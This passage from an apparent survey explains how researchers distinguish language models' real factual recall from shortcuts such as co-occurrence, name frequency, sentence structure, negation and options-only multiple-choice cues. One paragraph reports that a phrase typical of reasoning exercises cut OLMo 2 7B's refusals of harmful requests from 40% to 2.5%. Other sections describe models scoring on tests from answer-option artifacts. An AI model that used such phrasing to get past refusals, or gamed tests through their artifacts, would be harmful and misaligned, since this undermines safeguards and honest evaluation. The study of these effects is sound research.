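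Removing documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but barely changed accuracy on other facts. Moving such documents to an earlier stretch of training made the model learn the facts sooner. So co-occurrence in the training text helps cause correct answers. It is not the whole cause, because accuracy after the removal was still 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of a rule that always gives the relation's most common object. The model may have drawn on documents from earlier in training, or connected the two names through other documents. Its advantage over the rule disappeared only when every document that mentioned either the subject or the object was replaced, which was up to 43.7% of the text.

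This experiment still can't distinguish recall from a shortcut, because it removed documents that state the fact along with documents that only mention both entities. For example, some documents that mention Paris and France say that Paris is the capital, and others don't. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents, only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. A sharper test would remove only the documents that state the fact and check whether the model still gives the answer.

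Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, came closer to separating the two by teaching models the same facts in two ways. They invented 20 countries and gave each a capital that was famous for a particular animal. "Narrative" text stated the facts directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". "Referencing" text only implied them. For example, a passage might assign a colour to each of several cities, with green for Copperton, and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. Within such a passage, the right city appears with the country no more often than the wrong ones do.

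They trained existing models on one kind of text or the other. LLaMA 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had these scores, in percent:

| Task | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison (which city's animal runs faster?) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

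The two models look identical on direct questions, but the model trained on the plain statements did much worse on everything else. It gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not", which suggests that it had learned little more than which words go together. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same gap on multiple choice (42.5% against 100%), so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

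The two kinds of learning also seem to depend on different layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. Zhang and colleagues undid the new training one layer at a time. After narrative training, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third whichever text the model had trained on. When they reset the upper two thirds of the layers and trained the model again on the same narrative text, the multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%.

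This is good evidence that a model can answer a question perfectly from an association too weak to support other uses of the fact. It is less clear that co-occurrence made the difference, because the referencing passages also give the model practice in connecting two statements, which several of the harder tasks require. And if the wrong cities changed from passage to passage, the right one would still have appeared with the country most often overall. The experiment covers only facts added to a finished model, not facts learned in pretraining.

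Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch. The cue they studied was how often a single name appears in the training text. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model that picks the more frequent name will wrongly answer France, which appears about three times as often. At each stage of training, they checked how well the names' frequencies, their order in the question and the true values predicted the models' answers.

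The models first relied on frequency. This reliance peaked after about 200 steps of training and faded by step 1,000, after which the models favoured whichever name stood in a particular position. They learned to compare the true values only if at least 0.1% of their training text consisted of example comparisons. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the frequency phase nearly vanished. They had to choose different passages to do this, which may have changed the topics too, but the result is the most direct evidence so far that unequal counts cause a model to use frequency as a shortcut.

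The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. At the earliest available stage of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues did not alter the training text of these larger models, so the evidence from them is again correlational.

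### Searching the training text, where there is one to search

All this work depends on searching the text that a model trained on. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted names in Dolma, an open collection of 11 terabytes that they used to study the OLMo models. An ordinary text search for 100 names took 20 hours. With an FM-index, a compressed index that can count any string without reading the whole text, it took 20 minutes. Nadkarni and colleagues used WIMBD to find the documents in which two names occur. OLMoTrace, as *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes, matches phrases in a model's response to their sources in the training text.

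He and colleagues used their counts to find an effect that co-occurrence can't explain. They asked OLMo 2 models about pairs of names in relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, and tested each pair in both orders. The 13-billion-parameter model recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but struggled with the reverse. For married couples with one very frequent and one rare name, the 32-billion-parameter model recognised 70.9% of the marriages when the frequent name came first and 45.0% when it came second. When both names were frequent, the difference disappeared. A pair's co-occurrence count is the same in either order, so a model that relied on it alone would have answered both questions the same way.

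They conjecture that the model has had more practice in that direction because famous people appear more often as the subject of a sentence. All the pairs were true, so a tendency to say "yes" when a famous name comes first would give the same result.

Outsiders can't count words in the training text of most leading models because the companies keep it secret. Elazar and colleagues had to train their own RoBERTa for this reason. The usual alternative is to count words in a public collection and hope that the secret one is similar. Kang and Choi did this with the Pile for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found the same correlation as in the open models. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) used a substitute collection for Llama 2, so it could not confirm that the passages the model reproduced came from its training text. A substitute is probably good enough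 to tell a famous name from an obscure one, but it is much less reliable for a rare pair of names, where a handful of documents can determine which object is the most frequent.

He and colleagues also found the same asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and suggest that such behaviour could reveal which names are common in undisclosed training text. That inference assumes that frequency causes the asymmetry, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

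## What does changing the question show?

Most companies keep their training text secret, but anyone who can ask a model questions can also change those questions. A prompt transformation is a controlled change to a question where the tester knows in advance whether the right answer should stay the same.

### Two kinds of change

A model may be relying on a shortcut if its answer changes when a question is reworded, or stays the same when the question is changed to one with a different answer. The answer should still be Ottawa if we replace "The capital of Canada is" with "Canada has its capital in", or if we describe Canada without naming it. It should change if we ask about Canada's largest city or about Australia instead.

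| Change | Example | Right answer | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Canada has its capital in … | Ottawa | exact-match cue, prompt bias | subject-object cue |
| Indirect description | The country with a maple leaf on its flag has its capital in … | Ottawa | cues from the subject's name | pattern-object cue |
| Other relation | The largest city in Canada is … | Toronto | subject-object cue | exact-match cue |
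| Negation | The capital of Canada is not … | any other city | an answer that ignores "not" | whether that answer came from a cue or from recall |
| Other subject | The capital of Australia is … | Canberra | pattern-object cue | subject-object cue |

A model that relies on the subject-object cue answers "Toronto" to every paraphrase, so it looks consistent. Describing Canada indirectly removes the name but introduces other associations. For example, a maple leaf may also be associated with Toronto, whose ice hockey team is the Maple Leafs.

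### Rewording the question

ParaRel, an early test of rewording, measures consistency, which means giving the same answer to every paraphrase, whether or not the answer is right. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it from 328 patterns for 38 relations in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). All the models they tested had poor consistency, though it varied a lot between relations. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel measures consistency only where a subject has one correct object, and that the model has to choose from a list of that relation's objects.

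In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, of which GPT-4.1 did best on factual questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed two automatic checks of meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' answers, so that differences came from the wording.

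On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote over all the wordings. The majority result differed from the result for the original wording on 13.9% of the questions, but the overall score barely changed because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. For 29.7% of the questions, at least two wordings had different results.

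These figures overstate how often a right answer became wrong, because each result could be correct, incorrect or not attempted. The small model Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of the questions right, yet its result varied on 47% of the questions, so most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Still, some answers changed from right to wrong when the question was reworded, and others from wrong to right. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorised test questions can't explain all of these changes, since a model that had memorised the original wording should not do better on a paraphrase. This is evidence against the exact-match cue as the main explanation, but not against prompt bias, because a new wording can draw the model toward the right answer as easily as away from it.

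They also conclude that a model probably has the relevant knowledge if it answers at least one version correctly, because a random guess among thousands of cities would almost never be right. But a cue can make a correct guess more likely. BERT's top five guesses for an Italian composer's birthplace included the right city, and each new wording gives a model another try. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly suggests that a model that fails only on a paraphrase may know the fact but be unable to produce it reliably. Such a failure could equally mean that the model answered the original question by completing a memorized sentence or making a lucky guess.

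Faghih and colleagues tried to recover this hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence that paraphrasing recovers knowledge, because correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while wrong answers stayed at about 50%. GPT-4o did worse when it paraphrased first.

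### Is the changed question simply harder?

A model can encode a fact and still fail on a changed question. The new version may require extra knowledge, be ambiguous, or be worded so unnaturally that the model parses it incorrectly. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the researchers have accounted for these possibilities.

In *ObfusQAte*, Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025) made simple trivia questions harder by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write three obscured versions of each. The first replaces names with descriptions, so that "the telephone" becomes "the ability to converse audibly across long distances". The second also mentions tempting wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla. The third surrounds the question with irrelevant detail.

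| Version | Average length (tokens) | GPT-4o (% correct) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.6 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| Descriptions for names | 41.9 | 46.5 | 36.7 |
| Tempting wrong answers | 62.3 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 116.1 | 30.1 | 35.2 |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.)

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the new wordings disrupt the retrieval of memorised associations. That may partly explain the worse performance, but the longest versions are ten times as long as the originals, and a person who knew all the answers would probably do worse on them too.

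Some of the questions are also faulty. One version of "What is the capital of Australia?" asks whether the capital has more people than certain other cities, so "Canberra" doesn't answer it. A version of a question about the author of *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* describes Anita Loos as the author's contemporary, although Loos is the answer. Annotators had reviewed and corrected the questions, and two of them agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). So agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee good questions. *ObfusQAte* is a useful test of how models cope with convoluted questions, but we can't learn much about shortcuts from it.

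The most basic control is to check that people read both versions the same way. Five annotators judged about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs that Faghih and colleagues used, and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. The remaining few percent can matter. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of a set of mathematics problems using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of problems where the majority result differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for GPT-3.5. For the stronger models, a good part of the apparent instability may have come from paraphrases that changed the problem.

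A second control compares the change with another that is equally disruptive but should not trigger the shortcut. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze put a stray word in front of questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly, as in "Prussia? Munich is located in". On relations where many subjects share an object, accuracy fell from 100% by:

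- 22 points when the stray word was random, such as "Dinosaurs?"
- 48 points when it was a right answer to another question about the same relation, such as "Somalia?"
- 60 points when it was one of BERT's own less favoured answers, such as "Prussia?"

All three versions are equally odd as sentences, so the oddness explains at most about 22 points. The rest depends on which word it was. (A reader might take "Prussia?" as a hint, but hardly "Somalia?".)

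*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to both kinds of change. Its program generates questions from Wikipedia and alters names and dates by fixed rules. For example, it shortens "Cristiano Ronaldo" to "C. Ronaldo" to preserve the answer, or changes the name to "C. Smith" to create a false premise that the model should point out. Both edits are small and affect the same name, but noticing a false premise is a different skill from answering a question. Reviewers judged 189 of 200 sampled questions to be sound.

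It also helps to predict which wrong answer the model will give. If it relies on the subject-object cue, it should answer "Toronto" in particular, whereas its errors should vary if the question is merely harder. Tests where the correct answer should change are therefore more informative than tests where it should stay the same, because difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why a model would repeat its earlier answer.

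### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze also inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For relations where many subjects share an object, the larger BERT's first choice was the same with and without "not" in 45% of cases. As a control, they changed the subject instead, for example from Einstein to Newton. This generally altered BERT's ranking of candidate words significantly more than adding "not" did. BERT's predictions therefore depended on the subject and very little on the negation.

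Models in commercial use in 2026 still often repeat their original answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed questions like "What is the capital of India?" to "What is not the capital of India?" They also used "isn't", "never" and "by no means". They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 45% of the negated questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 34%. On sentence completions from RippleEdits, another factual dataset, the figures were 56% and 49%.

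Questions such as "What is by no means the capital of India?" are unnatural, so a model might reasonably treat them as mistakes and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check each negated question for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, and removed the 17% that failed. Most of the failures involved "never", which can suggest that something was not true at any time. Across all six datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to about half of the questions it had accepted as clear. However, it saw the original question and answer alongside the negated question during the check, and the check doesn't make the questions more natural.

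Two further findings suggest that unnatural wording isn't the whole explanation. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city, so they could make sense of such questions. The open models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Confidence seemed to make the answer harder to suppress, even though knowing an answer well should make it easier to rule out. This fits the internal mechanism that Yoon and colleagues propose.

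The results don't establish whether a repeated "New Delhi" came from the subject-object cue or from recall with the "not" ignored. The same is true of the negated anti-patterns in the word-count study.

Yoon and colleagues did find one cue that resembles prompt bias. Each model tended to give the same answers to negated questions, whatever the subject. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, changed its original answer in 53% of cases when that answer was not one of these, but in only 34% when it was. Ordinary training on negated questions made this worse. The model then scored high on PopQA, changing its answer to 97% of questions, but mainly through a new shortcut of repeating the same few replacements. When the original answer was already the usual replacement, the rate of change on the other datasets fell from 34% to 19%.

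### Sentence structure as a cue

A model may also associate a sentence's structure with a type of answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a sentence's sequence of word classes its syntactic template. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If, in the training data, questions with this template nearly always ask about countries, a model can learn to answer them with a country, whatever the words mean. One model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but makes no sense.

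A structure is a potential shortcut for a subject area if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole. Shaib and colleagues created this situation deliberately by taking facts from the largest part of LAMA and giving each relation its own sentence structure. None of the sentences stated the relation. For the country relation, for example, the sentence was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples.

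They tested each structure in five versions:

- Exact: the wording from training.
- Synonym: different words with the same meaning and structure ("is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to").
- Antonym: words with opposite meanings in the same structure.
- Paraphrase: the same meaning in a different structure.
- Disfluent: random words of the same classes ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under").

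They also used each structure with facts from another subject area, for example by asking about a country with the sentence structure used for musical or literary genres. The table gives the percentage of expected answers from the post-trained versions of the models, first within the same subject area and then in another.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
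| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |

This design answers the difficulty objection well, because the sentences are just as awkward in the subject area where the models scored over 90%. The drop must therefore come from the combination of structure and subject area. The smallest model also scored 90% on sentences with the same structure but reversed words, compared with 53% on sentences with the same meaning but a different structure.

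The antonym result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. In the country relation, the antonym version was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment from something means, if anything, being connected to it, so the right answer may not have changed. The low scores on the disfluent versions, of which "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme case, also suggest that structure alone is rarely enough.

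Some of the answers in the other subject area weren't errors either. One model completed "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "England", where the expected answer was "London". Since the sentence doesn't specify the relation, "England" is also a good answer. The experiment does show that a model can learn to use sentence structure to select which of a subject's associations to give. But the model had little other information to use here, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens after ordinary training.

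Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models, telling cues apart by the pattern of scores each should produce. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France, which is the subject-object cue, should score well on every version in every subject area, including the nonsense. A model that has memorised a sentence should score well only on the exact version. A model that relies on structure should also score well on the antonym and disfluent versions, but only within the original subject area. Combining several changes is much more informative than making any one of them.

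The main tests of finished models covered tweet sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another, so they bear only indirectly on factual questions. On the tweets, scores for the synonym version fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo 2 7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o mini and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%.

These comparisons have a serious problem. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which structures each model had seen with which task, so they sorted the structures by the model's own results. If a model answered an item correctly with a given wording, they counted that wording as belonging to the subject area, and if not, they counted it as coming from another. A model will do better on close variants of wordings it has already got right, so any sensitivity to wording would produce such a gap, even if the model had never linked sentence structure to subject area.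 Many of the scores are also simple fractions such as a third or five sixths, which suggests that some groups were very small.

Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what data those models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

They also found a possible safety problem. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of a sample of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when a phrase typical of reasoning exercises preceded each request. A phrase from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%, so an unfamiliar opening doesn't always make a model more compliant.

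### Real names and invented ones

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, avoid most of the difficulty problem by changing only a name. They gave three models short texts about a person and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, using only what the text said or clearly implied. If the text didn't contain the answer, the right response was "cannot determine", so the shortcut in this task is recalling a true fact about the person.

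The names belonged to 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia. For each person, Wang and Song created up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single small edit, and one unrelated invented name that suggested the same region and gender. Every name appeared in the same text, so no version was harder to read than another.

When the text contradicted what the models had learned about a famous person, for instance by describing a namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave the famous person's details. When the text left those details out, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled them in. It gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment, although the text mentioned only her fondness for walking and her vegetable patch. Across all the texts that left the details out, it gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage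 points more often for the real name than for the invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not do this at all.

Among the control names, those that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person had no effect, and near misses had an effect about 1% of the time, so GPT-5.6 Luna was not simply guessing from the sound of the name. Wang and Song developed their hypotheses on 300 of the people and then tested them on the other 695, where the effect on occupation was 16.3 points.

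Of the 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have missed nearly all of these errors. The instructions had ruled out assuming that a text about Sheryl Crow is about the singer, though that assumption is otherwise sensible. Pressure in the prompt also increased the effect on occupation, from 17.0 points to 25.7 with a threat to remove inaccurate annotators, and to 29.3 with a promised bonus for specific answers.

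Adding a sentence saying that the person might only share a famous name eliminated the effect. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, and its gender accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that contained the answer. Replacing the name with a placeholder also eliminated the effect, and gender accuracy rose to 100% because the model could still read the pronouns.

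## What does hiding part of the question show?

Researchers use "component masking" to mean either hiding parts of the question or disabling parts of the model. The tests described here hide parts of the question, which is also called question masking. Like rewording, this method works on any model that accepts questions.

If a model gives the same answer when the subject is hidden, the remaining wording of the question was enough to produce that answer. For example, a model might answer "jazz" when asked what kind of music Miles Davis played, and still answer "jazz" when a blank replaces his name. Hiding the relation and keeping the name tests for the subject-object cue in the same way.

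This doesn't prove that the model ignored the name when it was there. The model may have recalled a fact about Davis, even if it would also have guessed "jazz" without the name.

### Screening out questions that a model can guess

Masking can help researchers remove questions that a model can answer by a shortcut before anyone relies on a test's scores. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way. Its test questions require two facts joined by an unstated middle item, the bridge entity. One example is the unfinished sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the ...". To reason its way to the answer, a model must recall that Johansson was born in 1984, the bridge entity, and that the United States hosted the 1984 games. But a model could also say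 "United States" because that country has hosted the Summer Olympics most often.

To catch such guesses, Yang and colleagues adopted a method from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. They gave the model three versions of the question:

- the full question
- a version with a generic person, which opens "In the year the person was born"
- a version without the birth clause, which opens just "In the year"

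If the model answered the full question correctly and also produced "United States" for either of the other two, they discarded the question for that model.

Yang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that in such cases nobody can tell a guess from a reasoned answer. This cautious rule also discards questions where the model combined the two facts but would have guessed the same country anyway. It is most likely to discard questions with common answers. The remaining questions have rarer answers and may be harder for that reason alone.

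Neither masked version contains Johansson's name, so neither can detect a model that says "United States" because she is American. The original method did test for this kind of shortcut. Biran and colleagues give the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They hid the song in one version ("The spouse of the performer is") and the relation that leads from the song to Lennon in another ("The spouse of Imagine is"). The second version would detect a model that associates the song directly with Ono. Yang and colleagues write that Biran and colleagues overlooked subject-object shortcuts, which seems inconsistent with that prompt.

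Yang and colleagues chose their questions to avoid the subject-object cue. They kept only those whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. For questions about the country that hosted an event, they also required that country to differ from the person's country of birth, though their own example fails this requirement. For some types of question, they gave two models only the name of a person or university, asked them to guess the country, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, is the kind of case that passes.

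Masking removed 10% to 14% of the questions in Biran and colleagues' study, which began with 82,020 and kept between 70,334 and 74,056, depending on the model. That is a share of all the questions, including those the models got wrong. The share could be much higher among correct answers, which are the ones that need explaining. When Yang and colleagues applied all their filters together, measured success at combining facts fell to about a third.

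The rule also depends only on the answer the model gives. If "United States" comes a close second on the masked question, the question stays in the test, even though the same bias could push the model towards the right answer on the full version.

### Showing the options without the question

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can hide the whole question and show only the options. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right, so a higher score means the options contain clues to the right answer.

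Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave this task to four open models on three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models clearly beat a rule that always picks the most common answer position, by as much as 33 percentage points. To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers showed the question but made all four options identical or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models then beat the rule only once, by a small margin.

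Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions left out of that training. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Test | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
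| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with more options) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Several of these tests are revised versions of older ones, meant to fix their flaws. In the first TruthfulQA, a model could do well by picking the odd one out among four options. Its makers then cut the wrong options to one, but the trained model still got 83%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the right answer easier to spot.

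These scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is well above chance but far below the 41% reached with training.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 stronger models with no such training, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. To find out how the models did this, the researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of them wrote before answering. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Other reasoning used real knowledge. A model might reject an option because spiders don't eat grass, or work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed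 the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it didn't.

*BenchMarker* automates this distinction. It has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It reports a shortcut only if most of them choose correctly and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but the tool classed only 6% as having shortcuts. On HellaSwag, it still classed 31% as having shortcuts.

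The drop from 83% to 6% probably makes TruthfulQA look better than it is. *BenchMarker* also found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it examined appear online. A model that has seen a question in training may recognise its options and remember the rest, which would look the same as inferring the question. The memorisation test in *Artifacts or Abduction* is somewhat reassuring, but it covered older models and other benchmarks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they cannot rule out such leakage, though none of the guessed questions they examined repeated the original word for word.

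Even real inference is limited evidence that a model can answer a factual question, because people rarely supply four options when they ask one. Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options instead, having the model produce its own answer, and using a second model to compare that answer with the correct one. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right option but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question. On a set of mathematics problems, multiple-choice results often differed from a direct check of the model's own answers. In 85% of those disagreements, the model got multiple-choice credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

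Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also show how to repair a question that has a shallow cue. Their example asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because the other options all belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly answered with the glass bottle, which it picked as the odd one out.

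### A shortcut that exists may go unused

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a model that can answer without the question does not necessarily ignore the question when it has one. A model trained on the answers alone will learn whatever shortcuts they allow, but the same model trained with the questions as well might learn the knowledge needed to answer them.

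Researchers tested this on models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. On one standard test, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both. The researchers then took examples that a simple model had got right, either by seeing only the second sentence or by looking only for familiar words and phrases. They rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed, and left the second sentence, which contained the giveaway words, as it was. In one example, they changed the first sentence from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara. The second sentence, about a girl riding her ox in a desert, had contradicted the original but followed from the new version.

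A model that used only the unchanged sentence would have kept its old answer and been wrong on all 600 edited examples. The full model was right on 75% to 90% of them for seven of the eight kinds of edit, so it was using the context. On the eighth kind, where the answer should have changed from "neither" to "follows", it was right on only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger call success on partial input an "agnostic warning sign", meaning that the model might be ignoring the rest and that someone should check.

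In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models rely on the options in multiple-choice questions even when they can also see the question. They selected 820 questions to catch models that do this, using six commonsense tests that models can often answer from the options alone. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to rely on the options when given the full question.

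Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced one part of an example with the same part from another example chosen at random. In one task, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence becomes "The dog barked", a second sentence about some men does neither. A model that still says the second sentence follows from the first, or contradicts it, is ignoring the first sentence.

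On MNLI, a sentence-pair test where the second sentence often gives the answer away, models changed their verdict in only 47% to 82% of cases. Partial input was also highly informative on SQuAD 2.0, where models answer questions about a passage, but they changed their answer at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 became less attentive on MNLI as its prompt included more worked examples. It changed its verdict in 93% of cases with no examples and 62% with three sets, although its ordinary accuracy rose.

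Masking can identify a possible shortcut, but testing whether the model uses it requires changing the question. For the Olympics question, a tester could replace Johansson with Rihanna, who was born in 1988, when South Korea hosted the games. If the model answers "United States" to the masked question but "South Korea" for Rihanna, it didn't rely on the guess it made without the name. If it answers "United States" for Rihanna too, the guess is the likely explanation, provided that the model can correctly answer when she was born and who hosted the 1988 games. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test to models used to locate the error in an AI agent's failed run. It moves a single cue within the same record and leaves the actual error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

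However, a random swap can be too easy to notice. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues point out that a model that only checks whether two sentences share words would pass their test almost perfectly, because randomly paired sentences share few words. The same model would still fail on the sentences about judges and actors that McCoy and colleagues wrote to expose that shortcut.

### A failed guess does not rule out a shortcut

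Researchers also misread the opposite result. A question can contain a shortcut even if a model can't answer it without the subject. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with an artificial test in which each sentence of a pair begins with a code word, and the two code words together determine the answer. If the first sentence has A and the second has B, the second follows from the first. With A and F, the second contradicts the first, and with A and D, it does neither. The other combinations work the same way, so each code word appears equally often with all three answers.

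A model that sees just one sentence can only guess, because one code word doesn't reveal the answer. The two code words together do, so a model that sees both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either one. Masking one sentence would therefore make the test look free of shortcuts.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version in real data. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the first sentence, the score rose to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the full text. In one of these examples, the added noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The model correctly said that this sentence contradicts the missing one, apparently because children near cameras in the training examples were usually smiling.

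Factual questions have shortcuts of this kind too, such as guessing that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. If the name is hidden, "was born in" gives no reason to answer Sweden, and if the relation is hidden, the name is at least as likely to lead to Pippi Longstocking. The guess needs both the sound of the name and the request for a birthplace, so it can pass both tests. A memorised sentence can also pass them, because removing either part breaks the match. Masking is therefore good at finding answers that depend on one part of the question but poor at finding shallow combinations of the two. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a successful guess also doesn't reveal which cue produced it.

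### Masked questions are not normal text

Hiding words also creates ungrammatical text unlike what the model learned from, such as "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". If a model gives an odd answer, it may have been unable to guess from the remaining words, or the strange wording may have prevented a guess it could otherwise have made. In the second case, the question stays in the test as unguessable even though the model could have guessed the answer.

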